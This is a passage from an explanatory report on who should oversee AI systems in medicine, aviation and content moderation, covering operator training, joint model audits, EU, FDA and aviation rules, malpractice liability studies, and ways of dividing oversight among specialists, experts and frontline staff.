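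These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The researchers introduced the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The traffic light is the more plausible cause, since it showed physicians which answers to doubt. Like the monitor for brain-bleed tools, it would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

### Rehearsed emergencies and surprises

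Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, so they provide a good test of what training can do for an operator. In a study reported in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and presented emergencies as the pilots knew them from training. All 18 responded correctly to each one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways.

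The pilots evidently knew what to do, since they had just done it, but they had trouble recognising when to do it. Geven said that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice in recognising an emergency in its many forms. The Lion Air crews had similar trouble recognising that they should respond to MCAS with the runaway stabiliser procedure.

More varied training can help. Landman and colleagues taught 20 airline pilots to fly manoeuvres in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft, giving some predictable training and others unpredictable training (PsyPost, 2018). When surprised, the pilots with unpredictable training used the throttle and managed their airspeed more effectively. The study was small, but unlike the trials with physicians, it compared two kinds of training.

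A hospital could apply the same idea to the head-scan tool by inserting wrong results into practice cases without warning the doctors. If a course always announced that the next ten scans contained errors, doctors would learn to find errors they expected but get no practice in noticing an unexpected one at the end of a shift, after 200 correct results.

Practice can also build knowledge of the subject, though slowly. Bihorac describes a trial in which fourth-year medical students in China worked through cases with different kinds of AI help or none. A week after the AI tools were withdrawn, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those whose AI tutor had only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6 per cent got it right, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who had been able to ask for answers from the start and 9 per cent of those who had no AI. A single case is a crude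 test, but even in the best-performing group, about three-quarters of the students failed to make the diagnosis.

### Specialists and doctors working together

There seems to be little evidence on whether machine-learning specialists catch more errors after learning about the domain, for example by spending time on a ward or beside content moderators. In the thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) studied scientists and AI developers who worked together in life-science research, and concluded that domain experts need continuing contact with developers, beyond an initial course. Simkute also warns of a growing divide between new experts, who know a lot about AI but less about their subject, and experienced ones with the opposite strengths. But the study was mainly about getting experts to use AI, so it doesn't show which errors either group learned to find.

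In a joint audit, neither side has to learn the other's job. The best example is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. It examined five AI systems that judge whether a mark on the skin is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Two were smartphone apps for the public.

The engineers trained a separate image generator to probe each system. Starting with a real photograph, the generator made two similar versions, one that the system rated more likely to be cancer and one that it rated less likely. Any difference between the two was a clue to what the system relied on. The generator produced only pictures, so two dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. They worked independently on thousands of images, without knowing which version was which, and could write down anything they noticed.

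All five systems relied heavily on how dark the mark was, as dermatologists do. Several also responded to things that should not matter, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or a pink tint across the whole picture. A heat map would probably have missed the tint, because it shows which parts of a picture influenced a model and the tint was everywhere.

The engineers then checked the finding about colour by making 20,260 images pinker or less pink and running them through the systems again. Pinker images made one system less likely to report cancer and one of the apps more likely. A change of lighting or camera could therefore change the answer. The dermatologists could not have altered the images or run this test themselves, and the engineers needed them to judge which differences were medically reasonable.

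The audit also showed why agreement with experts is a poor measure of quality. The system that agreed most with the dermatologists about which image looked more like cancer was not the most accurate at detecting melanoma.

Joint audits have limits. The dermatologists could report only what they saw and could put into words, so they may have missed patterns that mean nothing to a person. They could not tell whether darker skin in an altered image represented a different skin tone or poorer light. DeGrave and colleagues also had to leave out some prominent systems because the developers would not share them. Once an audit has found a fault, someone still has to explain it. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and data scientist on the team, said in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that one system's training images might have included many melanomas on hairy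 skin, which the developer could check but a doctor using the app could not.

Some findings require knowledge that engineers and medical specialists may lack. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar method at Google, where a panel of clinicians, social scientists and others interpreted the altered images. One model estimated haemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen in the blood, from photographs of the eye. Its estimates were lower when people wore thicker eyeliner, probably because women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin than men.

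Another model could identify patients' race from chest X-rays, apparently partly from the position of the collarbone. The collarbone appears in a different place when staff X-ray a patient in bed instead of standing up, and the racial mix of patients differed between the two kinds of image. Radiographers, who position the patients, would be well placed to suggest that this explains the pattern. The explanation remained a hypothesis, since the method can show what a model responds to but not why the pattern exists in the data.

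### What teaching can supply

Some gaps are easy to close. An operator can learn in minutes that a model can be biased, that its developers trained it in another country or that a function like MCAS exists. Other gaps take much longer, and some have nothing to do with what a person has learned:

| What the overseer lacks | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the system | Pilots did not know about MCAS | Tell them |
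| Recognition of unfamiliar failures | 747 pilots struggled with emergencies in a new form | Varied practice with surprises |
| Judgement in the subject | A moderator misreads Palestinian Arabic | Years of experience, or someone who has it |
| Enough cases | A doctor sees 100 scan results a month | Pooled records |
| Time | A moderator has six seconds for a post | More staff or fewer cases |
| Information about the case | A radiologist does not know that the patient has become drowsier | A call from the doctor at the bedside |

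If the emergency doctor who uses the head-scan tool also had a PhD in statistics, they would know how to detect a doubling of the error rate but would see too few cases to do it reliably. Access to the whole hospital's results would help only if someone had time to check them, and the doctor is busy treating patients.

A data scientist who spent a month in the emergency department might learn that patients often move during scans and that staff don't always record blood thinners. They could then ask for a new field in the patient record, or look for errors in blurred scans. But back at a desk, they still wouldn't know that a particular patient had moved during a scan that morning unless someone had written it down.

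## Whom do law and liability make the overseer?

Few laws specify which kind of expert should oversee an AI system. Aviation law names the pilot, and US rules on medical software rely heavily on the clinician who uses it. EU law mostly lets organisations choose. Lawsuits also affect oversight, because a doctor who expects a jury to punish them for overruling a tool will probably overrule it less often.

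### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product. The head-scan tool would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

Article 14 deals with the provider, usually the company that developed the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

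- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

No single group is best at all of these, but the Act refers to overseers in the plural, so a hospital can divide the work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

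The Act does not define "necessary" or name a profession. Some flexibility makes sense in a law that covers both exam grading and border checks, but it also makes a token appointment easy. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. McClune's opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) argues that the overseer is often someone the company already had, including senior staff who lost their jobs and came back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Such people may know the subject very well without having the authority to stop anything.

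Support may turn out to be a harder requirement to meet than competence, training or authority. A radiologist with 15 seconds for each scan could have all three and still be unable to correct the tool. A court might decide that support includes enough time, but the question is open because the duty to provide support does not apply yet.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Like Meta's two-reviewer rule, this is weaker against mistakes that both reviewers are likely to make, such as confusing two people who look very alike. If EU or national lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, they can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do some of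 its worst harm.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. But technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The wording on competence, training, authority and support is unchanged in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

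| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a company puts the first copy of a product on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that product without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a head-scan tool in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer, although medical device law and doctors' professional duties would still apply.

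The amending law also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small companies. For the next year, EU law on AI therefore requires little specific knowledge from the people who oversee high-risk systems.

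### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA uses the clinician's ability to check a recommendation to help decide which software it regulates. Its current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026. Software that supports clinical decisions escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria in US law:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
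2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal definition of a competent overseer. The FDA (2026) recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. Clinicians should be able to see whether the development data resemble their own patients and how well the software performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. A machine-learning specialist would ask about much of this, and the guidance calls for it in a form that a doctor can use.

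The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review software's advice on a critical, urgent decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. It also notes that urgency increases automation bias. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can be exempt from regulation, but software that uses the same facts to predict an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The head-scan tool fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so the FDA regulates it however well its output is explained.

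The test's main weakness is that it concerns only what the software is intended to make possible. Under the guidance, developers may sometimes need to test whether users can understand the software, but there is no minimum for how many wrong recommendations clinicians must catch. The experiments with heat maps and written reasons showed that a doctor can have an explanation and still follow bad advice.

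The guidance is also more lenient toward software that gives only one answer. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. But somebody has to judge that no other option is appropriate, and a clinician who sees a single answer has less to prompt them to consider alternatives.

### Pilots and manufacturers

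Aviation law is unusually clear about who decides during a flight. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule to the extent necessary. International rules give the pilot in command similar authority.

The required knowledge is also specific to the system. An airline captain needs a licence, a separate qualification for the type of aircraft and regular checks. The AI Act has no equivalent of a type qualification. A hospital could move a radiologist from one company's scan tool to another's without any outside body testing whether the radiologist knew how the new tool fails.

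But the pilot has authority over the flight, not the design. The manufacturer must show the regulator that dangerous failures will be rare enough and that crews will have the information they need to deal with them. It must also report certain faults after the aircraft enters service, and the regulator can order changes to every aircraft of that type. Engineers are therefore responsible for systemic oversight and pilots for real-time oversight, but each group depends on the other. The 737 MAX's pilots, for example, had final authority over an aircraft whose manuals did not mention MCAS.

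The AI Act will not replace this arrangement. The EU intends to include the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in its aviation rules, which have their own authorities and certification procedures.

### Qualified staff for complaints

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is the main EU rule on who must check content moderation, which is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. It requires online platforms, except most small ones, to let users complain about moderation decisions. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

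A platform may remove a post automatically, but a person has to play some part if the user complains. The law thus leaves users to start most human checks, although many wrong removals go unappealed.

The article also does not define "appropriately qualified". Very large platforms must publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and describe those moderators' qualifications and language skills. These disclosures could reveal that a platform has too few moderators who read Latvian, but they would not reveal a shortage of moderators who understand Palestinian Arabic, because Arabic is not an official EU language.

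Very large platforms also have to assess and reduce the wider risks of their services and pay for independent audits. That work suits policy specialists and engineers better than moderators who review individual posts, because it concerns patterns across many posts.

| Rules | Person they rely on | Knowledge they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone the deployer assigns | "Necessary" competence and training |
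| FDA's test | Health professional who uses the software | Clinical training, plus information about the software |
| Aviation law | Pilot in command for the flight, manufacturer for the design | Licence, type qualification and regular checks for the pilot |
| Digital Services Act | Staff who supervise complaints | "Appropriate" qualifications |

### How juries judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

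A law can give doctors the right to overrule an AI tool, but fear of a lawsuit can discourage them from doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study of this problem that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025.

The researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer, and the patient died. Participants read different versions of what an AI tool had found, and some also learned how often it made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

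| What jurors read about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "no bleed" results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when the tool had found the cancer. Telling jurors the tool's error rate reduced the share who ruled against a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

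These results could make radiologists order more follow-up scans. Suppose that without AI, a radiologist would order one whenever the chance of a bleed was above 2 per cent, because below that level the trouble of another scan outweighed the expected cost of a lawsuit. If the chance of losing in court rose from 56 to 73 per cent after the tool flagged the scan, that threshold would fall to about 1.5 per cent, even if the flag had not changed the radiologist's medical opinion. Some of the extra scans would find bleeds, but many would follow false alarms that the radiologist could otherwise have dismissed.

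The jurors' reaction is defensible, since a doctor who ignores a correct warning has arguably made a worse mistake than one who had no warning. But jurors see only the overrides that ended badly, because a patient whose doctor correctly dismissed a false alarm has no injury to sue over. A radiologist could correctly dismiss 200 false alarms and still be sued for dismissing one real one.

Participants in the mock trials read a short account and did not hear opposing experts or deliberate as a real jury would. Most real malpractice claims also settle before trial. The percentages are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of a doctor's chance of losing.

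An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to countries where court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, decide such cases.

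### Protecting the doctor or the patient

A practice can protect a doctor in court without helping the patient. Bernstein's group asked 282 people acting as jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI tool flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the tool had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the tool's result, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, but the jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports.

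A hospital might therefore require two readings for legal reasons. That could also improve diagnosis, but this study did not measure accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, people who formed an opinion before seeing the AI system's advice did no better when the system failed. A second reading also takes time away from other patients.

Fear of lawsuits may also weaken systemic oversight. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. All of them worried that relying on an AI system uncritically could be negligent, and one was unsure how recording whether they accepted or rejected its advice would affect their liability. If doctors believe a lawyer may later use a recorded override against them, some will avoid recording it. The hospital would then lose the pooled override records that could reveal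 a rise in errors.

On the other hand, a hospital that audits its tools can give doctors better legal protection. Jurors were more lenient when they knew the tool's error rate, which a doctor can't work out from their own cases. A data scientist's audit could therefore help a radiologist justify an override in court.

The effect of liability may also depend on how heavy it is. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) suggests, using a mathematical model, that doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear the legal risk, and too much when it is high. High liability gives the developer more reason to make the tool accurate, which encourages doctors to rely on it. The result is theoretical, but it gives legislators a reason to consider how developers respond to liability as well as how doctors do.

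*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. The disclosures would help doctors judge when to override a tool. A complete shield would be harder to justify, because it could also protect a doctor who accepted an obviously wrong answer without looking at the patient's scan.

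### Blame without control

Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that the public consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that people see the operator as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

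One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Without denying that the pilots made mistakes, Elish argues that blaming pilot error overlooks how automation had reduced their practice in manual flying and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

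A later criminal case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona while the car's safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to manage people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

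The driver could have braked, and so had some control over the outcome they were blamed for. But punishing the driver did not change Uber's decision to rely on one person to watch a system that usually needed no help, a kind of work that Sterz and colleagues say people cannot do reliably.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government policies led him to object more generally that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools that governments should not use at all. For example, an agency might want to use a tool that wrongly accuses some people of benefit fraud, and answer critics by promising that an official will review every accusation. If the official cannot reliably recognise the errors, the promise makes the tool seem acceptable without making it much safer. The agency can also blame the official when something goes wrong.

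Green would require an agency to justify using the tool and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan.

Defenders of laws such as the AI Act can reply that the overseer is only one of several safeguards. Under Article 14, oversight should deal in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The deployer must then monitor the system and suspend it if necessary. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that users alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias, and argues that oversight also depends on better design and on users and developers working together.

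The law can hold people responsible for an AI system's outputs even if nobody approves each one. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with a lift. If a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be responsible, even though nobody was deciding when it should move.

Layered duties answer Green's objection only if each party fulfils its own duty. They fail if a developer relies too heavily on the overseer, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The objection applies more strongly to the FDA's test than to the AI Act, because some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device partly on the basis of the clinician's supposed ability to review its recommendations.

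A regulator could reduce this danger by asking for evidence about the overseer as well as the tool. For example, the developer of the head-scan tool could count radiologists as a safeguard only after reporting how many of the tool's missed bleeds they found during ordinary shifts. Article 14 requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, but it does not expressly require that figure.

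## What follows from giving each group the final say, or dividing it?

An organisation can give the final say over an AI system to machine-learning specialists, domain experts or operators, or it can divide the decisions among them. The final say may be the last word on a single output, or it may be the power to change or stop the whole system. For the head-scan tool, the four designs might look like this:

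- Specialist-led: data scientists choose the score at which the tool raises an alert, track its errors and decide when to retrain or withdraw it. Emergency doctors follow its output.
- Expert-led: a senior radiologist rules on the scans and decides whether the hospital should keep the tool.
- Operator-led: the emergency doctor accepts or rejects each result, and nobody reviews the decision.
- Divided: the emergency doctor decides what to do for the patient now, a radiologist settles disagreements, and a data scientist watches the error rate. A named person can suspend the tool.

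| | Specialist-led | Expert-led | Operator-led | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No delay for single outputs, but days or weeks to fix a fault | Minutes to months for each case | Seconds or minutes | Quick for most outputs, slower for disputed ones |
| Information | Patterns over thousands of cases | Knowledge of the subject, plus whatever is on record | What is happening to this patient, flight or queue | Potentially all of these, if people share them |
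| Authority | Can change the system, but may be unable to demand experts' time | Colleagues tend to accept their rulings | Usually limited to single outputs | Depends on clear rules about who decides what |
| Independence | Away from the daily work, but sometimes judging their own model | Good, unless they chose the tool or rely on it | Low, because they also have to get the work done | People can check one another |
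| Workload | Small for each output | Very large if they review everything | Added to an already busy job | Spread out, with extra work to coordinate it |
| Cost | Data systems and scarce staff | Many hours of expensive time | Low on paper | High to set up |

### The case for each design

Specialists are a good choice when a system produces far more outputs than people could read and a single mistake does little harm. They can find a fault in the totals and remove it everywhere at once. Schlicker and colleagues found that most doctors in their heart-sound experiment didn't notice that the tool had got worse, and concluded that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability. A hospital or developer can use monitoring tools to track changes in the mix of patients, while a doctor has to treat those patients under time pressure. But Schlicker and colleagues also want doctors to contribute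 their clinical judgement, so their argument supports moving some of the responsibility away from doctors rather than leaving everything to specialists.

A specialist in charge still depends on what other people know, and those people may not cooperate. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at a large fashion company for four years. The developers needed to learn from store managers, finance managers and the staff who allocate stock, but had no authority over them. They succeeded in one project and failed in another. It helped when it was clear whose job a task was, when the task was central to that job, and when different people did it in much the same way.

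The study is about building AI tools, but a data scientist who audits the head-scan tool could easily have the same problem. If the radiologists say they are too busy to check 500 scans, the data scientist has no ground truth to measure errors against. Someone senior to both has to set aside time for the radiologists to check the scans.

Expert-led oversight suits a small number of serious cases where people dispute the right answer, such as the posts that the Oversight Board considers for months. Doctors' organisations often argue for something like it. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine involves judgement, context and accountability. That argument is strong for difficult decisions, but it doesn't settle whether a physician has to check every output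 or could oversee the system as a whole.

Operators should have the final say when somebody has to act before anyone else can look, or when they know something that isn't on record. Both are true of a pilot in an emergency. Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that doctors who use AI devices should have a central role in monitoring them, because they are "uniquely positioned" to detect subtle problems, failures specific to one setting and the effects of drift that automated monitoring may miss.

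The evidence supports relying on frontline operators to catch failures specific to one setting, such as when an emergency doctor knows that a patient moved during the scan. It is much weaker for drift, because one doctor sees too few cases. Siontis and colleagues, whose commentary presents no new data, also want dashboards, automatic checks and technical teams. In practice, they propose dividing oversight, with doctors at the centre.

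Dividing oversight lets each group look for the failures it is best placed to notice, as Finlayson and colleagues proposed for dataset shift, but it can also lead each group to assume that another is looking. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an illustrative case in its 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. An AI tool moved urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiographer saw an abnormality on a child's scan but did not flag it, believing that the tool would. The supplier knew that the tool was not designed for children, but the radiographer did not. The tool left the scan where it was in the list, and the radiologist found the bleed several hours later.

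### How many errors each design leaves

An expert's value depends heavily on which cases reach them. Suppose a tool gives 10,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 400 are wrong, and operators have the final say. If they catch half of the wrong outputs but also reject 2 per cent of the 9,600 correct ones, they remove 200 errors and add 192. That leaves 392 errors, which is hardly better than the tool alone.

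The operators made 392 overrides, of which 200 were right and 192 wrong. The number of overrides happens to equal the number of errors left when operators have the final say. If a domain expert who is right 90 per cent of the time reviews only these overrides, the expert will get about 39 of them wrong. Adding the 200 errors that the operators never questioned gives a total of about 239.

The same expert would do harm by reviewing every case. If the expert decided all 10,000 afresh with 90 per cent accuracy, that would produce 1,000 errors, more than twice as many as the tool makes. The expert is useful where operators overrode the tool, because the tool was right in only about half of those cases. Where operators accepted the tool's answer, it was right 98 per cent of the time.

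| Arrangement | Errors left | Cases for the expert | Expert's time at 5 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators have the final say | 392 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert decides every case afresh | 1,000 | 10,000 | 833 hours |
| Expert reviews operators' overrides | 239 | 392 | 33 hours |
| The same, after a specialist removes a fifth of the tool's errors | 195 | 354 | 29 hours |

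The example may overstate how well the expert would do, since disputed cases are probably harder than average. But the expert could do much worse than in the example and still improve on the operators' decisions, because that only requires being right about slightly more than half of the overrides.

A bigger weakness is that the expert never sees the 200 errors the operators accepted. In the last row of the table, a data scientist finds that one old scanner causes a fifth of the tool's errors and corrects the problem. The tool then makes 320 errors instead of 400, and the operators and the expert reduce these to about 195. To find out how many errors the operators still accept, the data scientist could have a random 500 of the accepted outputs checked against later evidence. This sample would contain about ten errors, which is enough for a rough estimate.

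An expert also takes time to reply, so the organisation needs a rule about which answer to follow in the meantime. If the emergency doctor thinks the head-scan tool has missed a bleed, the safest rule is to treat the patient as urgent until a radiologist has read the scan.

### Nurses between the alert and the doctor

Two American health systems have put a nurse between a sepsis model and the doctor. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, an earlier alert system had exhausted staff with alarms without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes its successor, Sepsis Watch, which the hospital launched in November 2018.

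Duke sent the alerts to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, rather than to busy emergency department staff. One nurse at a time followed all the emergency patients on a tablet, read the records of those at high risk and phoned the emergency doctor. Patients went onto the treatment list only after the doctor had independently reviewed the case and agreed.

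Duke limited alerts to what one nurse could handle, up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The doctor had the final say about each patient, but a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders received weekly reports and approved all changes to the system. The project team built a page that tracked the model's inputs and outputs by day and by week.

Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, or more than four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. Sendak and colleagues did not report whether patients did better.

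For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the emergency doctors a few months after the launch. Both groups said they did not know enough about machine learning to judge whether the model was valid. Nurses often waited for more information in a patient's record before they felt confident enough to call, which used up some of the time the early warning gave them. Doctors complained that the calls interrupted them. If a doctor was busy resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait an hour or two to talk to them.

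The nurses' distance from the emergency department gave them time to look at the alerts, but it also weakened their authority. One nurse said it would be hard to press for antibiotics because the doctors didn't know the nurses or what they did.

One of the doctors noticed that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later. The calls came so regularly that the doctor could see the pattern without statistics. A data scientist would want to know about it because it suggests a possible fault. Like the original Epic model, Sepsis Watch used clinicians' own actions as inputs, so some of its warnings may have reflected what doctors already suspected. Sandhu and colleagues also quote a doctor who knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call, although two cases are too few to show how often the model missed sepsis.

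At the University of California San Diego, the alerts went to nurses who were already working in the emergency department. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied this system, COMPOSER, at two hospitals in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. An emergency doctor there might have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see an alert only after opening the right patient's chart. Nurses open charts more often. The nurse could reply to an alert that there was no sign of infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify the doctor immediately.

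The nurses chose to notify the doctor in about 55 per cent of cases. There were fewer than two alerts per nurse each month. In earlier tests at the same setting, only about one alert in five had been correct, so a good nurse could spare doctors many pointless interruptions. To judge the nurses as overseers, one would also need to know how many of the patients they did not report turned out to have sepsis.

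Over the first five months, 9.5 per cent of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated from earlier data that 11.4 per cent would have died without COMPOSER, a difference of about 22 lives. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group from the same period, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

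It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the nurses. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse had promised to notify the doctor, but nurses may have made that promise for patients who looked especially ill and would have been treated quickly anyway. A fairer test would be to send the alerts to nurses in some departments and directly to doctors in others.

In San Diego, the team monitored COMPOSER for drift rather than expecting nurses to notice it from two alerts a month. A dashboard checked whether the model's inputs stayed within their usual range, and the team measured its accuracy every two weeks. They had agreed in advance how far accuracy could fall before they would retrain the model.

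### Putting one person in charge of the audits

Most hospitals did not build their own AI tools and can't spend 8,000 hours on one. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists therefore recommends a simpler division of labour. Clinical teams, medical physicists, IT staff and safety leads all take part in monitoring, but each department names one person to be responsible for it and report regularly to the clinical director. Under the guidance, each hospital decides how often to audit and how many cases to check, depending on the risk.

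The college suggests tracking how often people disagree with the tool. If disagreement over collapsed lungs rose from 3 to 8 per cent between two audits, for example, the department would examine those cases and monitor the tool more closely. A rise could mean the tool has got worse or that a new group of doctors trusts it less, so someone with radiological training has to look at the scans.

An example in the guidance shows why hospitals should also audit after every software update. At one breast-screening site, an update to the mammography equipment changed how the images looked, and the AI tool began flagging nearly half of all women for recall, three times as many as before. The increase would have been obvious to the clinical team, but correcting it required a technical change to the tool's alert threshold.

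The other fault was harder to notice. A new version of a tool for measuring lung nodules gave a different nodule count from the old version in 80 per cent of scans. In about 20 per cent of patients, the measured size differed enough to change their follow-up care. A doctor who saw only the new measurement would have had nothing to compare it with. The audit found the problem by running both versions on the same scans.

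### From approval to sampling

Utah has approved two pilots in which AI systems prescribe medication and the final say moves from a physician to the software in stages. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions and, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, is meant to relieve clinics of routine renewals that follow established guidelines. Nolla Health's system issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and similar treatments.

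| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves first | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | No such stage reported | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician checks a sample | About 10 per cent | Weekly |

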